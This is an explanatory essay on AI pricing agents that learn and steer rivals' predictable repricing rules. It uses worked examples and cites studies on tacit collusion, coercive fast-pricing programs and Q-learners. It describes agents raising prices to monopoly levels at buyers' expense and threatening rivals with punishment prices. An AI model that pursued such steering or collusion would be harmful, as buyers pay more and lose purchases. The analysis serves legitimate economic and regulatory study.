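# Should AI agents refrain from exploiting the predictable rules of other agents?

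## What it means to exploit another agent's rule

Automated agents now set prices, place bids and haggle on behalf of firms, and many of them follow fixed rules that an outsider can work out by watching. One agent exploits another's rule when it learns how the other will respond and then chooses its actions to produce that response. The clearest example comes from online shopping.

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for $30. The second shop uses a bot that copies the first shop's price within minutes. The first shop uses a more capable agent to set its prices, and the agent detects the copying. A shop that raises its price alone would ordinarily lose customers to its rival, but here the bot will soon match the increase. The agent raises the price to $36, and the bot follows. Both shops earn more on each kettle, and buyers pay $6 more at either shop.

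The *steering agent* works out the rule and chooses its actions for the response they will cause. The bot is the *rule-follower*, because its next action is a fixed, learnable function of what others do. Buyers are the *third party*, who bear the outcome of the two agents' interaction but make no choices in it. Each agent acts for a *principal*, the person or firm that takes the profit or loss. Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, a student note in the Stanford Law Review, calls the two kinds of pricing program "persuasive" and "gullible". A gullible program can react to a competitor but cannot identify when cutting its price would be profitable.

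A shop whose costs had gone up would also raise its price, and the bot would copy that rise too, but the shop would not be steering the bot. An agent is steering if it would have chosen a different price had the rival's price stayed the same. This can happen without anyone at either firm intending it. Schwartz points out that a program that learns from its own profits, and whose only competitor copies it, receives nearly the same data as a monopolist would. The program can therefore end up charging a monopolist's price.

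### Who gains and who loses

Steering a rule-follower can turn out in quite different ways for the people involved.

| Who gains and who loses | Example |
|---|---|
| The steering agent gains and the rule-follower's owner loses | A supplier's sales script takes 2 per cent off after every refusal. A buying agent keeps refusing until the script reaches its lowest price. |
| Both agents gain and a third party loses | Both kettle shops earn more, at the buyers' expense. |
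| Only the steering agent gains | A rival's bot always charges 20 per cent more than the steering agent. As the steering agent raises its price, the rival's price climbs past what most buyers will pay. The rival loses sales, and buyers pay more. |
| Everyone gains | A warehouse's program gives loading slots to whoever books first. A courier's agent books early, for an hour when the yard is usually empty. The courier waits less, the warehouse avoids a queue and parcels arrive sooner. |

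The kettle case is the central one because the party best placed to object profits from it. A supplier that loses money to a buying agent will eventually notice the loss in its accounts and rewrite the script, but the owner of the matching bot sees profits rise. Schwartz argues that such a firm has little incentive to improve its program, and that both sellers have reason to leave the arrangement alone even if they discover it. Buyers have a complaint, but they see only two shops charging the same price, which also happens under healthy competition. The US Federal Trade Commission has made allegations of this type about Project Nessie, an Amazon program that raised prices where it predicted rivals would follow.

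Rule-following is not harmful in itself. A bot that matches or undercuts a rival's price will follow it down as readily as up, so the effect depends largely on which rival the bot follows and whether that rival raises or lowers its price. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online sellers, found that firms cut their prices by about 17 per cent when they adopted repricing tools, and that market prices fell by nearly 10 per cent. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi found that sellers with pricing algorithms could push the price of the most prominent offer up or down on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium.

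### Some terms from game theory and machine learning

An example can explain most of the vocabulary. Suppose two coffee carts compete outside a station, and a cup costs each of them $1 to make. Each cart's daily sales are 70 cups, minus 20 for every dollar in its own price, plus 10 for every dollar in its rival's price.

A *best response* is the action that does best given what the other side is doing. If the rival cart charges $4, the best response is to charge $3.25, which earns a profit of about $101 a day. Matching the $4 price would earn $90.

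The *competitive price* is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Economists call this the Nash equilibrium of a single round. For the carts it is $3. At that price each cart sells 40 cups and makes $80, and either one would make less if it changed its price while the other kept charging $3.

The *monopoly price* maximises the sellers' joint profit, so one owner of both carts would charge it. Here it is $4, and each cart sells only 30 cups at that price but makes $90. Any price above $3 is *supracompetitive*.

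*Consumer surplus* is the most buyers were willing to pay, minus what they paid. A commuter willing to pay up to $5 for a coffee gets $2 of surplus at the competitive price of $3 and $1 at the monopoly price of $4. Another commuter, willing to pay up to $3.50, buys the coffee at $3 but not at $4. That lost purchase also counts as harm, although no sales record includes it.

In a *repeated game*, the same players face the same choice again and again and can see what happened in earlier rounds. The carts open every morning, so the price one seller sets today can change the rival's price tomorrow.

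Repetition allows *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Suppose both carts charge $4. One could cut its price to $3.25 and make an extra $11 that day, but if its rival then dropped to $3 for good, the first cart would be back to making about $80 a day instead of $90. Both owners can work this out without speaking, so neither cuts.

*Enforcement* is a response that makes price-cutting unprofitable. A simple form is *tit-for-tat*, which repeats the other side's last move. A matching bot does this with prices every few minutes, even if its owner has never thought about enforcement.

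*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. A commuter who tries several routes and drifts towards the quicker ones learns in a similar way. For a pricing program, the reward is usually profit. *Self-play* means training an agent against copies of itself, as a chess player might practise by playing both sides. The agent can practise endlessly, but only against one kind of opponent.

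### The rules that sellers use

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, sort pricing rules by what triggers them: a competitor's price, the seller's own recent sales, or the time of day or week. Rules that react to competitors are the most common, partly because they are quick. A sales-based rule responds to a rival's price cut only after the seller has lost some customers.

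According to Schwartz, a seller using a standard competitor-based tool chooses whose price to follow, how far above or below it to set their own, and a floor and a ceiling. If the followed price was *q* in the last round and the chosen gap is *d*, a matching bot charges *q* and an undercutting bot charges *q* − *d*, within those limits. Someone who watched the bot through a handful of price changes could write down the whole rule.

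Amazon's *Automate pricing* is free with a professional seller's account and usually updates a price in less than 15 minutes. The seller can follow the Featured Offer (the one behind the main purchase button), the lowest price in the store, or a price outside Amazon, and can price below, at or above it. Amazon requires a minimum price, but the maximum is optional. Walmart's *Repricer* requires both, according to its guide, updated in May 2026. Walmart also offers some sellers an alternative that uses machine learning to adjust prices and increase the total value of their sales.

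In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each tied the price of a book about flies to the other's, with no ceiling. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other charged 1.270589 times. Each full round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book's price passed $23 million. The increase came from the interaction of the two rules, not from either bot steering the other. Schwartz points out that ceilings would have made the episode harder to spot, because the prices would have climbed to the top of the plausible range and stayed there.

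Sellers can also buy such tools from specialists. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) lists 185 of them from 130 firms. Among vendors that publish their fees, the cheapest tools cost a small shop a few dozen euros a month or less. About 57 per cent of the tools were advertised as using AI or learning by themselves. The catalogue relies on the vendors' own descriptions, and vendors have an incentive to advertise AI, so the share of tools that follow simple rules may well be higher than the remaining 43 per cent.

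It is harder to establish how many sellers use them, and the best-known count is old. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, could not see sellers' software, so they looked for sellers who behaved like bots. They counted a seller if its price for a product changed at least 20 times and moved closely in step with the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own. In data from late 2014 and the summer of 2015, they found 543 such sellers. These were only 2.4 per cent of the sellers they observed, but between them they covered 513 of the 1,641 best-selling products in the sample. Wang and colleagues cite the study as showing that over a third of sellers used simple rules, which confuses sellers with products. Lowering the cut-off from 20 price changes to 10 raises the count to 918 sellers and 678 products. Best-sellers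 also attract more competing sellers than other products, so the share across the whole marketplace was probably lower.

A 2017 European Commission inquiry, summarised in McDermott Will & Emery's *European Commission Final Report on E-Commerce Sector Inquiry*, found that 53 per cent of responding retailers tracked competitors' online prices, and that almost 70 per cent of those used software to do so. Retailers that track prices don't necessarily follow them automatically. More recently, Calzolari and Hanspach point to evidence that over half of the sellers on Bol.com might be using algorithmic pricing, and they expect the share on Amazon to have grown considerably since 2015. That seems a safe guess, given how cheap the tools have become.

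### How exploiting a rule differs from hacking, lying and price-fixing

Unlike a hacker, who gets into a system without permission, the kettle agent never touches its rival's software. It changes its own price, which it has every right to do, and the rival's bot reads that price because its owner set it to. Schwartz still finds the comparison with hacking useful for what it suggests about the bot's owner. If developers should answer for software that is unreasonably easy to break into, perhaps firms should answer for pricing programs that are unreasonably easy to lead. The analogy concerns carelessness in the bot's design and does not make the kettle agent an intruder.

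Lying is a closer comparison, and it can be hard to distinguish from exploiting a rule. The steering agent has told the bot nothing false, because anyone who clicks on the $36 offer gets a kettle for $36. But if the agent listed a kettle it did not have, at a price it never meant to honour, purely to influence the bot, the listing would be deceptive even though only a machine was reading it.

Price-fixing requires an agreement. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes a 2016 British case in which two sellers of posters and frames agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK marketplace, then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The kettle shops have no such agreement, and the owner of the matching bot may not know that anything has happened. But buyers could pay the same inflated price in either case.

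So an agent can exploit a rule, and cost buyers a lot of money, without hacking, deceiving anyone or making an agreement. How far can it raise prices this way, and against which rules? Do learning programs and language models find such strategies without being asked, and has this happened in real shops? If it is wrong, who should be responsible: the steering agent's principal, the firm that let a naive bot set its prices, or the marketplace that supplied the bot? And could developers train an agent not to exploit such rules, and check that it doesn't, without also teaching it to ignore its competitors?

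## How leading a price-matching bot raises prices

Suppose two websites sell downloadable maps, and an extra download costs neither of them anything. Each site's daily sales are 12, minus 2 for every dollar in its own price, plus 1 for every dollar in its rival's price:

*q*₁ = 12 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ and *q*₂ = 12 − 2*p*₂ + *p*₁

A seller that takes its rival's price, *p*₂, as given does best by charging (12 + *p*₂)/4. If both sellers do this, they each charge $4, the competitive price. Each sells 8 maps a day and makes $32.

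Now the second seller hands its pricing to a matching bot. When the first seller raises its price from $4 to $5, the bot does the same, and the first seller sells 7 maps and makes $35. If the rival had stayed at $4, the first seller would have sold 6 maps and made $30, which is $2 less than it made before the increase. Because the first seller is in effect choosing one price for both sites, its profit is *p*(12 − *p*), which is highest at $6. Each site then sells 6 maps and makes $36. Since the two sellers are identical, $6 is also the monopoly price, so the first seller reaches the price a cartel would choose by maximizing its own profit.

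With this demand, consumer surplus is (*q*₁² + *q*₁*q*₂ + *q*₂²)/3, which equals *q*² when the prices are equal. It falls from $64 to $36 a day, so buyers lose $28, while the sellers together gain $8. The remaining $20 is the value of the purchases that buyers no longer make.

### The leader's calculation

Let *r*(*p*) be the price the bot charges when the leader charges *p*. The leader chooses *p* to maximise its profit π₁(*p*, *r*(*p*)). At the best price,

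∂π₁/∂*p*₁ + (∂π₁/∂*p*₂) × *r*′(*p*₁) = 0

The first term is the effect of a small price increase on the leader's profit if the bot's price doesn't change. In ordinary competition, the leader stops raising its price when this term reaches zero. The second term is the leader's gain from a higher bot price, multiplied by how much the bot changes its price for each dollar the leader changes its own. This term is positive whenever the products are substitutes and the bot follows increases, so the leader raises its price further than it otherwise would. At $4 the first term is zero and the second is 4, so a one-cent increase earns the leader about four cents a day.

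Xu proves a more general result in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*. If one of two rule-based sellers switches to a program that fully learns the other's rule, and the program settles on a steady price, neither seller's price will be lower than before. The proof assumes, among other things, that the rule never responds to a price increase with a cut and never prices above the leader. Matching bots and undercutting bots both meet these two conditions.

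Real bots respond after a delay, and the leader earns less until they do. When the map seller raises its price from $4 to $6, it makes only $24 until the bot matches it, $8 less than before. It then makes $4 more per round than it did at the old price, so it recovers the loss after two rounds. If the bot updates every 15 minutes, the whole process takes under an hour.

Because the bot takes time to match, the leader could also drop its price from $6 to $4.50 when both are at $6, and make $40.50 until the bot matched. Xu shows that a sufficiently patient seller forgoes this gain and stays at the price given by the one-round calculation. In the map example, a seller would settle at about $5.71 if it valued the next round's profit at 90 per cent of the current round's, and at $5.97 if it valued it at 99 per cent. Rounds are minutes apart in online retail, so almost any business is patient enough.

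### Why the exploited side can gain more

Suppose the bot undercuts by 50 cents instead of matching. The leader now sells 11.5 − *p* maps, so its best price is $5.75 and it makes $33.06. The bot charges $5.25 and makes $38.06. The leader learned the rule and raised the price, but it gains only $1.06 a day, while the bot's owner gains $6.06 without doing anything, because both prices have risen and the bot's is lower.

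This gives a firm a good reason to keep a simple bot. In Xu's model, a firm that keeps its rule while its rival upgrades to a learning program earns at least as much as the rival. If the firm would earn less when both upgrade, the choice resembles a game of chicken, in which each firm wants one of them to upgrade but prefers that the other do it. So a bot that looks carelessly designed may be the more profitable choice, and its owner may be aware of this.

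The division of the gains reverses if the bot prices above the leader, which Xu's assumptions rule out. If the bot always charges 20 per cent more, perhaps because its owner believes the brand deserves a premium, the leader's best price is $7.50 and the bot charges $9. The leader makes $45. The bot's owner sells one and a half maps a day and makes $13.50, less than half of what it made under competition, and consumer surplus falls to $15.75.

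### When the rival's program is faster and smarter

A matching bot sets its price without regard to its own profit. A better program would choose the most profitable price each time the other seller changed its price. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) study sellers that update their prices at different speeds, including the case where a slow seller sets a price and such a program quickly picks its best response.

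The slow seller can still lead, but it gains much less. The fast map site's best response is $3 plus a quarter of the slow site's price, so *r*′ is a quarter, compared with 1 for a matching bot. The slow site charges $4.29 and the fast one $4.07. Both earn slightly more than $32, with the fast site earning more. Prices rise by at most 7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with a matching bot. The harm from leading therefore depends heavily on how mechanically the rival follows.

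Brown and MacKay find that the slower firm may not want to catch up. In their example, two equally fast firms each earn a profit of 1. If their speeds differ, the slower firm earns 1.08 and the faster one 1.21, so if both were fast, one of them would pay up to 8 per cent of its profit to become slow.

They also consider two firms that both commit to pricing rules. If either rule depends on the rival's price, competitive prices are no longer a possible outcome. Even innocent-looking rules can support the monopoly price, which is 1.5 in their example. Each program charges 1 plus a third of the other's price, and neither firm can gain by changing its rule. These rules contain no threats and do not depend on past behaviour, so a regulator without detailed knowledge of demand could not distinguish them from ordinary competitive reactions.

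To estimate the size of the effect, Brown and MacKay fitted the model to prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers, two of which could change prices within an hour while two others did so weekly. In the model, average prices were 5 per cent higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously. The simulation assumes that all five retailers have the same costs, and it uses Google searches as a stand-in for market shares. Because it is built on the theory, it gives a plausible size for the effect but can't confirm that the theory is right.

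### Steering with a threat

In the cases so far, the steering agent moved first and the rule responded. In Brown and MacKay's *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), the steering agent writes the rule instead. It is the firm with the fast pricing program. Its rival has no program and is *myopic*, meaning that it sets whatever price earns the most in the current period and ignores later periods. This makes the rival the rule-follower. Even if competent people run it, anyone who knows its costs and customers can predict its next price.

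Myopia rules out ordinary tacit collusion, because a seller that ignores future profits cannot be deterred by the threat of a future price war. The fast firm avoids this problem by retaliating immediately.

The firm needs two advantages to do so. The first is speed. If its program can reprice every 15 minutes and the rival only once an hour, the program's response is in force for three-quarters of each hour. Brown and MacKay call this fraction α. The second is commitment, which means that the firm rarely rewrites its program, even though the program changes prices all day.

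The fast firm picks a pair of target prices, *p*ₐ for itself and *p*ᵦ for its rival. Its program charges *p*ₐ as long as the rival charges *p*ᵦ. If the rival charges anything else, the program switches to a punishment price *P*, which in the main version of the model is simply the fast firm's best response. The rival will go along with the targets only if, for every other price *x* it might try,

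πᵦ(*p*ᵦ, *p*ₐ) ≥ (1 − α) πᵦ(*x*, *p*ₐ) + α πᵦ(*x*, *P*(*x*))

The left side is the rival's profit from complying, and the right side is its profit from trying *x*. For a fraction 1 − α of the period, the rival benefits from having changed its price before the program reacts, and for the rest it faces the punishment. As α rises, the rival has less time to benefit before the punishment begins. The fast firm chooses the targets that earn it the most while satisfying this inequality.

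For the map sellers, with instant reaction and full commitment, the fast site's best targets are $5.79 for itself and $6.37 for the slow site. At these prices the fast site makes $39.33 and the slow site makes $32.14. If the slow site cuts its price to $5, the program immediately drops the fast site's price to $4.25, and the slow site makes $31.25. The most the slow site can make by departing from its target is $32.14, at a price of $4.29. That is the same as it makes by complying, so it has no reason to cut, and the fast site could leave it a few cents extra to make sure it complies.

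With the rival at $6.37, the fast site could briefly make $42.20 by dropping its price to $4.59, which would undermine this arrangement. Committing to leave its program alone removes that temptation.

#### Why the fast firm beats a cartel member, and buyers do worse than under a cartel

Under full collusion each map seller would make $36. The slow site would accept as little as $32.14, the value of its best alternative. The fast site takes the $3.86 difference by pricing below its rival and pushing the rival's price up, which shifts customers to the fast site. The example in Brown and MacKay uses different demand but has the same pattern. The competitive price is 1 and the collusive price is 2, while the fast firm charges 1.93 and its rival charges 2.15. The fast firm earns 1.21, compared with 0.75 under competition and 1 in a cartel. Its rival earns 0.76.

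A cartel would never choose these prices, because it would consider both members' profits and keep their prices in line with each other. The fast firm considers only its own profit. Its rival's price rises above the monopoly level, so some buyers switch to their second choice and others buy nothing. In the map example, the sellers' joint profit is $71.47, compared with $72 under a cartel, and consumer surplus is $35.27, compared with $36. Everyone except the fast seller would be better off under a cartel.

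These results come from an extreme case. With full commitment but slower reactions, Brown and MacKay find that the fast firm earns more than its cartel share once α exceeds roughly 0.5, and that the rival's price exceeds the monopoly level only when α is above roughly 0.8. When α is below about 0.4, the slow rival earns more than the fast firm. Prices are above the competitive level throughout, so buyers lose even when the outcome is no worse than a cartel.

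The punishment can also be simply matching the rival's price. If the program reacts instantly and the two firms are alike, the rival then chooses the monopoly price, for the same reason that the first map seller chose $6. It is therefore hard for an outsider to tell whether a matching bot's owner picked the default setting without thinking or chose matching so that the other seller would raise its price.

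### What happens when the rival learns by trial and error

The threat works only if the slow seller understands it, which is a strong assumption. The program lifts the threat only at exactly $6.37, a price that a shop owner would be unlikely to find by experimenting. Brown and MacKay therefore also test a rival that knows nothing about the program and may not know it has a competitor. After each period, this rival compares its last two prices and the profits they earned, then raises its price if the higher one earned more and cuts it if the lower one did. Many online shops run similar price experiments.

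Against such a rival, the fast firm uses a smoother rule and charges a fixed percentage of the rival's price. Suppose the fast map site always charges 90 per cent of the slow site's price. The slow site makes $30.40 at a price of $4, $32.50 at $5 and $32.40 at $6. It eventually settles near $5.45, where it makes $32.73 and the fast site makes $37.49. The slow site's customers do mind high prices, but whenever it tries a lower price, the fast site's program cuts too and takes back the customers the slow site would have won. From its own records, the slow site would therefore conclude that its customers don't mind high prices much.

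The slow site has unknowingly done the leader's calculation from earlier in this section by finding the best price against the fast site's rule. But here the fast site chose the rule with this result in mind.

Brown and MacKay simulated the process with α at 0.7, starting the slow firm below the competitive price. Its price rose past the competitive level and settled at the fast firm's target after about 20 periods. They then tried 1,000 starting prices for each combination of reaction speed and learning step size. For every reaction speed, some step size brought prices to the target in under 10 periods on average. When two firms set prices simultaneously and both learned this way, prices settled at the competitive level, so the learning method alone did not cause the increase. Random swings in demand made individual runs noisier but did not change the average outcome.

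The percentage rule is weaker than the threat. Even with instant reactions, it brought the slow firm's price to only 1.73, short of the collusive price of 2, and the slow firm kept more of the profit. The fast firm in the simulations also starts out knowing the demand curve and the best rule, so it never has to learn anything. Programs that must discover such strategies from scratch have a much harder task.

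The table puts the different kinds of steering side by side for the map sellers.

| Situation | Prices | Daily profits | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | $4 each | $32 each | $64 |
| Leading a matching bot | $6 each | $36 each | $36 |
| Leading a bot that undercuts by 50 cents | Leader $5.75, bot $5.25 | Leader $33.06, bot $38.06 | $42.44 |
| Leading a bot that charges 20 per cent more | Leader $7.50, bot $9 | Leader $45, bot $13.50 | $15.75 |
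| Slow seller leads a fast program that best-responds | Slow $4.29, fast $4.07 | Slow $32.14, fast $33.15 | $61.21 |
| Fast program threatens a slow seller | Slow $6.37, fast $5.79 | Slow $32.14, fast $39.33 | $35.27 |

A marketplace can partly control which of these situations its sellers are in by limiting how often they change prices and what software they use. Brown and MacKay calculate that a marketplace that valued buyers' surplus at least as much as sellers' profits would allow no seller an advantage in speed or commitment. One that valued buyers' surplus half as much as sellers' profits would allow moderate advantages in both.

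### Where leading fails

The further the bot undercuts the leader, the more customers the leader loses. Suppose the map bot undercuts by $1 but never goes below $4. Leading it would mean charging $5.50 and making $30.25. The leader would make more by charging $4, which the bot would match, earning each of them $32. In this market, leading is less profitable than charging $4 once the undercut exceeds about 69 cents.

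That result depends on the floor. Without it, a leader that returned to $4 would face a bot charging $3 and make only $28, so $5.50 would still be its best price. Leading would then be a way to limit its losses, and buyers would still be about $14 a day worse off than under competition.

**Near-identical products.** In the map example, a $1 price gap moves one customer a day from the more expensive site to the cheaper one. If the maps were almost the same, that gap might move 20, and competition would bring the price down to about 55 cents, with each site making $6.25 a day. A leader could tolerate a bot undercutting it by 50 cents when customers had a favourite site, but here it would lose nearly all of them to the bot and make at most $1 a day.

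With a matching bot, similar products have the opposite effect. Customers never see a price gap, so the leader can still raise the price on both sites to $6, eleven times the competitive price. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with identical products. Participants built pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones, and pairs of rules then competed for 50 rounds. In each round, the lower price won the only sale, with ties settled at random. Average prices were highest in a version that gave participants a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. The experiment tested how people choose rules, and no participant was learning a rival's rule in order to lead it. But it suggests that identical products don't prevent high prices when a matching rule is readily available.

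The threat in the 2025 model is also stronger when the firms' products are closer substitutes, because customers switch more easily and a fast firm can take more of them from a disobedient rival.

**Price ceilings.** If the matching bot won't go above $5, the leader stops at $5 too, because above that it would be raising its price alone. Each site then makes $35, and consumer surplus is $49. Xu also studies a capped matching rule, and the leader's best price there is again the cap. A ceiling at the competitive price would prevent the increase, but the bot's owner would have to know that price and would give up profit by setting the ceiling there.

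**High price floors.** If the matching bot has a high price floor, the leader can earn more by undercutting the floor than by leading prices up. With a $5 floor, for example, the leader can charge $4.25 without being matched and make $36.13 a day, slightly more than the $36 it would make by leading the bot to $6. The bot's owner makes $31.25. Buyers pay less than if the leader had raised both prices, although the owner presumably set the floor to protect its margin, not to help them.

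**New entrants.** A price of $6 a map leaves room for a third seller. Suppose one enters with a similar product and sets its own price. Assume also that each site's customers now respond half as strongly to each of the two rivals' prices, so the competitive price is still $4. When the leader raises its price, the bot still matches it, but both now lose customers to the newcomer. The leader's best price therefore falls from $6 to about $4.70. The newcomer charges about $4.17 and earns more than the leader.

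Entry helps less if the newcomer also installs a matching bot. Xu's result extends to a market with one leader and several followers, so in the map example the leader could then raise all three prices back to $6. A fast firm that can threaten each of its rivals can also keep prices high when there are more sellers. Brown and MacKay find that under the strongest form of coercion, prices are still 18 per cent above the competitive level with 10 rivals.

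Whether the leader can raise prices may depend more on which price the bot copies than on the number of sellers. If the bot copies the lowest price in the market, it will keep matching the newcomer's low price when the leader raises its own, leaving only the leader at the higher price.

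## What simple learning algorithms do against fixed pricing rules

The seller that led the map bot to $6 knew its own demand curve and the bot's rule. Pricing software often starts without either piece of information and has to learn from its own sales. Many economists study this kind of learning with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that the computer scientist Chris Watkins proposed in 1989.

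### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each *state*, which in pricing usually means the prices sellers charged in the last round, and a column for each price the learner could charge next. The entry *Q*(*s*, *p*) estimates the total profit the learner will make if it charges *p* in state *s* and prices as well as it can afterwards. Later profits count for less in this total. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, a dollar earned next round counts as 95 cents.

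In each round, the learner finds the row for the current state and charges the price with the highest number. Some of the time it explores instead, by picking a price at random. Researchers usually let it explore constantly at first and then less and less. Once it has seen its profit π and the new state *s*′, it updates the one number it has just tested:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × (π + δ × highest number in row *s*′)

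The last bracket is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best option in the new state. The learning rate α, often about 0.15, sets how far the old estimate moves towards that total.

Suppose the first map site uses a Q-learner that can charge only $4 or $6, and the second site's bot copies whatever the learner charged in the last round. With δ at 0.95 and enough practice, the table settles at these values:

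| Bot's current price | Learner charges $4 | Learner charges $6 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $32 now, $704.60 in the long run | $24 now, $708.00 in the long run |
| $6 | $40 now, $712.60 in the long run | $36 now, $720.00 in the long run |

In both rows, charging $4 earns more today, but charging $6 is worth more in the long run because the bot then charges $6 in the next round. The learner therefore ends up charging $6 whatever the bot is charging.

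The learner has to explore before it settles on $6. If every entry starts at $640, the value of making $32 a round for ever, the learner's first attempt at $6 earns $24 and lowers the entry for $6 to $638.80. The price increase then looks like a mistake, and a learner that stopped exploring could go back to $4 for good. The entry recovers only after the learner has charged $6 often enough while the bot was also charging $6.

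### Two learners, and a dispute about what they learn

The best-known pricing experiment with Q-learning tested two learners against each other, rather than a learner against a fixed rule. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave each program 15 possible prices and a memory of one round in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. In the main experiment, their profits ended up 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory, which could not respond to a cut, priced close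 to the competitive level.

Other researchers doubt that this apparent enforcement is real, or that it matters in practice. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel concluded in 2022 that there was "no immediate reason for alarm". The version published in 2026 argues that Q-learners take far too long to learn to collude to be useful to a firm. Both firms must also commit to the same algorithm, settings and starting time, and that much coordination would itself suggest a cartel. They must do this even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed the algorithm.

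High prices can also arise by accident. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove that two Q-learners can get stuck at a high price because neither happened to try undercutting while exploring, so neither learned that it is profitable. Economists call this *spurious* collusion, whereas *genuine* collusion relies on reward and punishment. Q-learners can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. The proof shows only that the probability of getting stuck at a high price is above zero, so this outcome could still be rare.

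Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, found that learning algorithms charged more when they kept meeting the same rival than when the researchers kept switching their rivals. In an unplanned analysis, the increase was just as large when the researchers hid the rival's prices, which makes punishment impossible. When prices were visible, a third to a half of the apparent punishment was what any seller would do for its own profit after a rival's price cut. The reaction that Calvano and colleagues observed is therefore weaker evidence of enforcement than it first seemed, although their result for programs without memory still suggests that responses matter.

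Much of this dispute doesn't apply when one of the sellers follows a fixed rule, because the firms don't need to synchronise anything and the learner's problem has a definite best answer.

### A learner against an undercutting bot

Wang and colleagues compared the two situations directly in a study they first posted in 2022 and revised in December 2025. All the prices, profits and numbers of rounds below come from their 2023 draft.

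The paper's main market has two sellers with similar products that cost 1 to supply. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92, and sellers choose from ten evenly spaced prices between them. The first seller always uses a Q-learner. The second uses either another Q-learner or a rule that charges one step, about 0.05, below the first seller's last price. The paper also tests a matching rule. Each pairing ran 100 times.

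| Second seller's program | Its final price | Its profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 1.787 | 0.320 |
| Undercutting rule | 1.870 | 0.361 |
| Matching rule | 1.914 | 0.337 |

The undercutting bot earned 13 per cent more than a Q-learner in the same position. Its price was one step below the first seller's, so the first seller was charging the monopoly price. At those prices, the demand formula gives the first seller a profit of about 0.31, well above the competitive 0.22 but slightly less than it would make against another learner. Buyers do worst, since the standard formula for this kind of demand puts consumer surplus about 39 per cent below its competitive level with two learners and about 51 per cent below with a learner and an undercutting bot.

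The pattern held when Wang and colleagues replaced the Q-learner with two more advanced methods that use neural networks instead of a table. Pairs of these programs settled at prices of 1.68 and 1.59, while an undercutting bot facing one of them ended up at 1.89 and 1.84.

#### Why a fixed rule is easier to learn

When two programs learn at the same time, each one's changing prices make the other's experience out of date. Both begin by pricing at random, and a fairly low price does best against a random rival, so both move to low prices as they explore less. Each then faces a rival with lower prices than the one it learned from, so low prices earn less than it estimated, and its estimates for them fall. Once those estimates drop below the estimates for middling prices, both programs move up to middling prices. These do well enough that their estimates never fall below those for high prices,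 so prices stop rising at about 1.79. The 2025 revision calls this problem "simultaneous exploration".

A bot with a fixed pricing rule responds the same way throughout training. If the learner charges 1.92 in one round, the bot always charges 1.87 in the next. Each entry in the learner's Q-table therefore has one correct value, and repeated visits move the entry towards it. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy against such a bot if it explores enough. It has no such guarantee against a rival that is also learning, whereas no-regret learners can at least match the best single fixed price in the long run.

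The learner finds a policy that Wang and colleagues call "always cooperate". It went straight back to the monopoly price after they forced it to cut, and it kept charging that price when they forced the bot to cut. Retaliating would only cost the learner money, because the bot returns to a high price only after the learner does. An investigator who tested the learner for punishment would find none, since the bot does all the enforcement by copying the learner's price.

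The learner needed about 40,000 rounds to settle against the bot, compared with 350,000 for two learners. Most of that gap is probably because Wang and colleagues made exploration fade almost seven times as fast in the runs with a bot, and a Q-learner generally settles only when it has nearly stopped exploring. A steady rival may well speed up learning, but these figures don't show by how much.

### More sellers and closer substitutes

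Collusion usually becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. For Calvano and colleagues' learners, the gain in profit fell from 85 per cent of the maximum with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Replacing one learner with a rule-based bot partly offsets this. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 draft, three Q-learners settled at a price of 1.46, not far above the competitive price of about 1.37. When the third seller was instead a bot that undercut the cheaper of the other two, its price settled at 1.65 and its profit rose by 36 per cent. In their revision, Wang and colleagues report that simple rules can raise prices in markets with up to five sellers, where learners alone typically fail to collude.

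The 2023 draft also includes a test with more realistic demand. Wang and colleagues estimated how 25,339 shoppers on JD.com, a large Chinese online marketplace, had chosen between five similar products in March 2018, then simulated pricing programs selling to those shoppers. With one rival learning and three undercutting, the remaining seller made 4.9 per cent more with an undercutting rule than with a Q-learner, and 9 per cent more if it chose the best size of undercut. With two rivals learning, the gains were 3.9 and 6.8 per cent. All four gains are smaller than the 13 per cent in the simple market.

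In the draft, the bot beat the Q-learner no matter how similar the products were. In the revision, when products are very similar, a learner and a bot instead produce *Edgeworth price cycles*, in which sellers undercut each other until one jumps back to a high price and the undercutting resumes.

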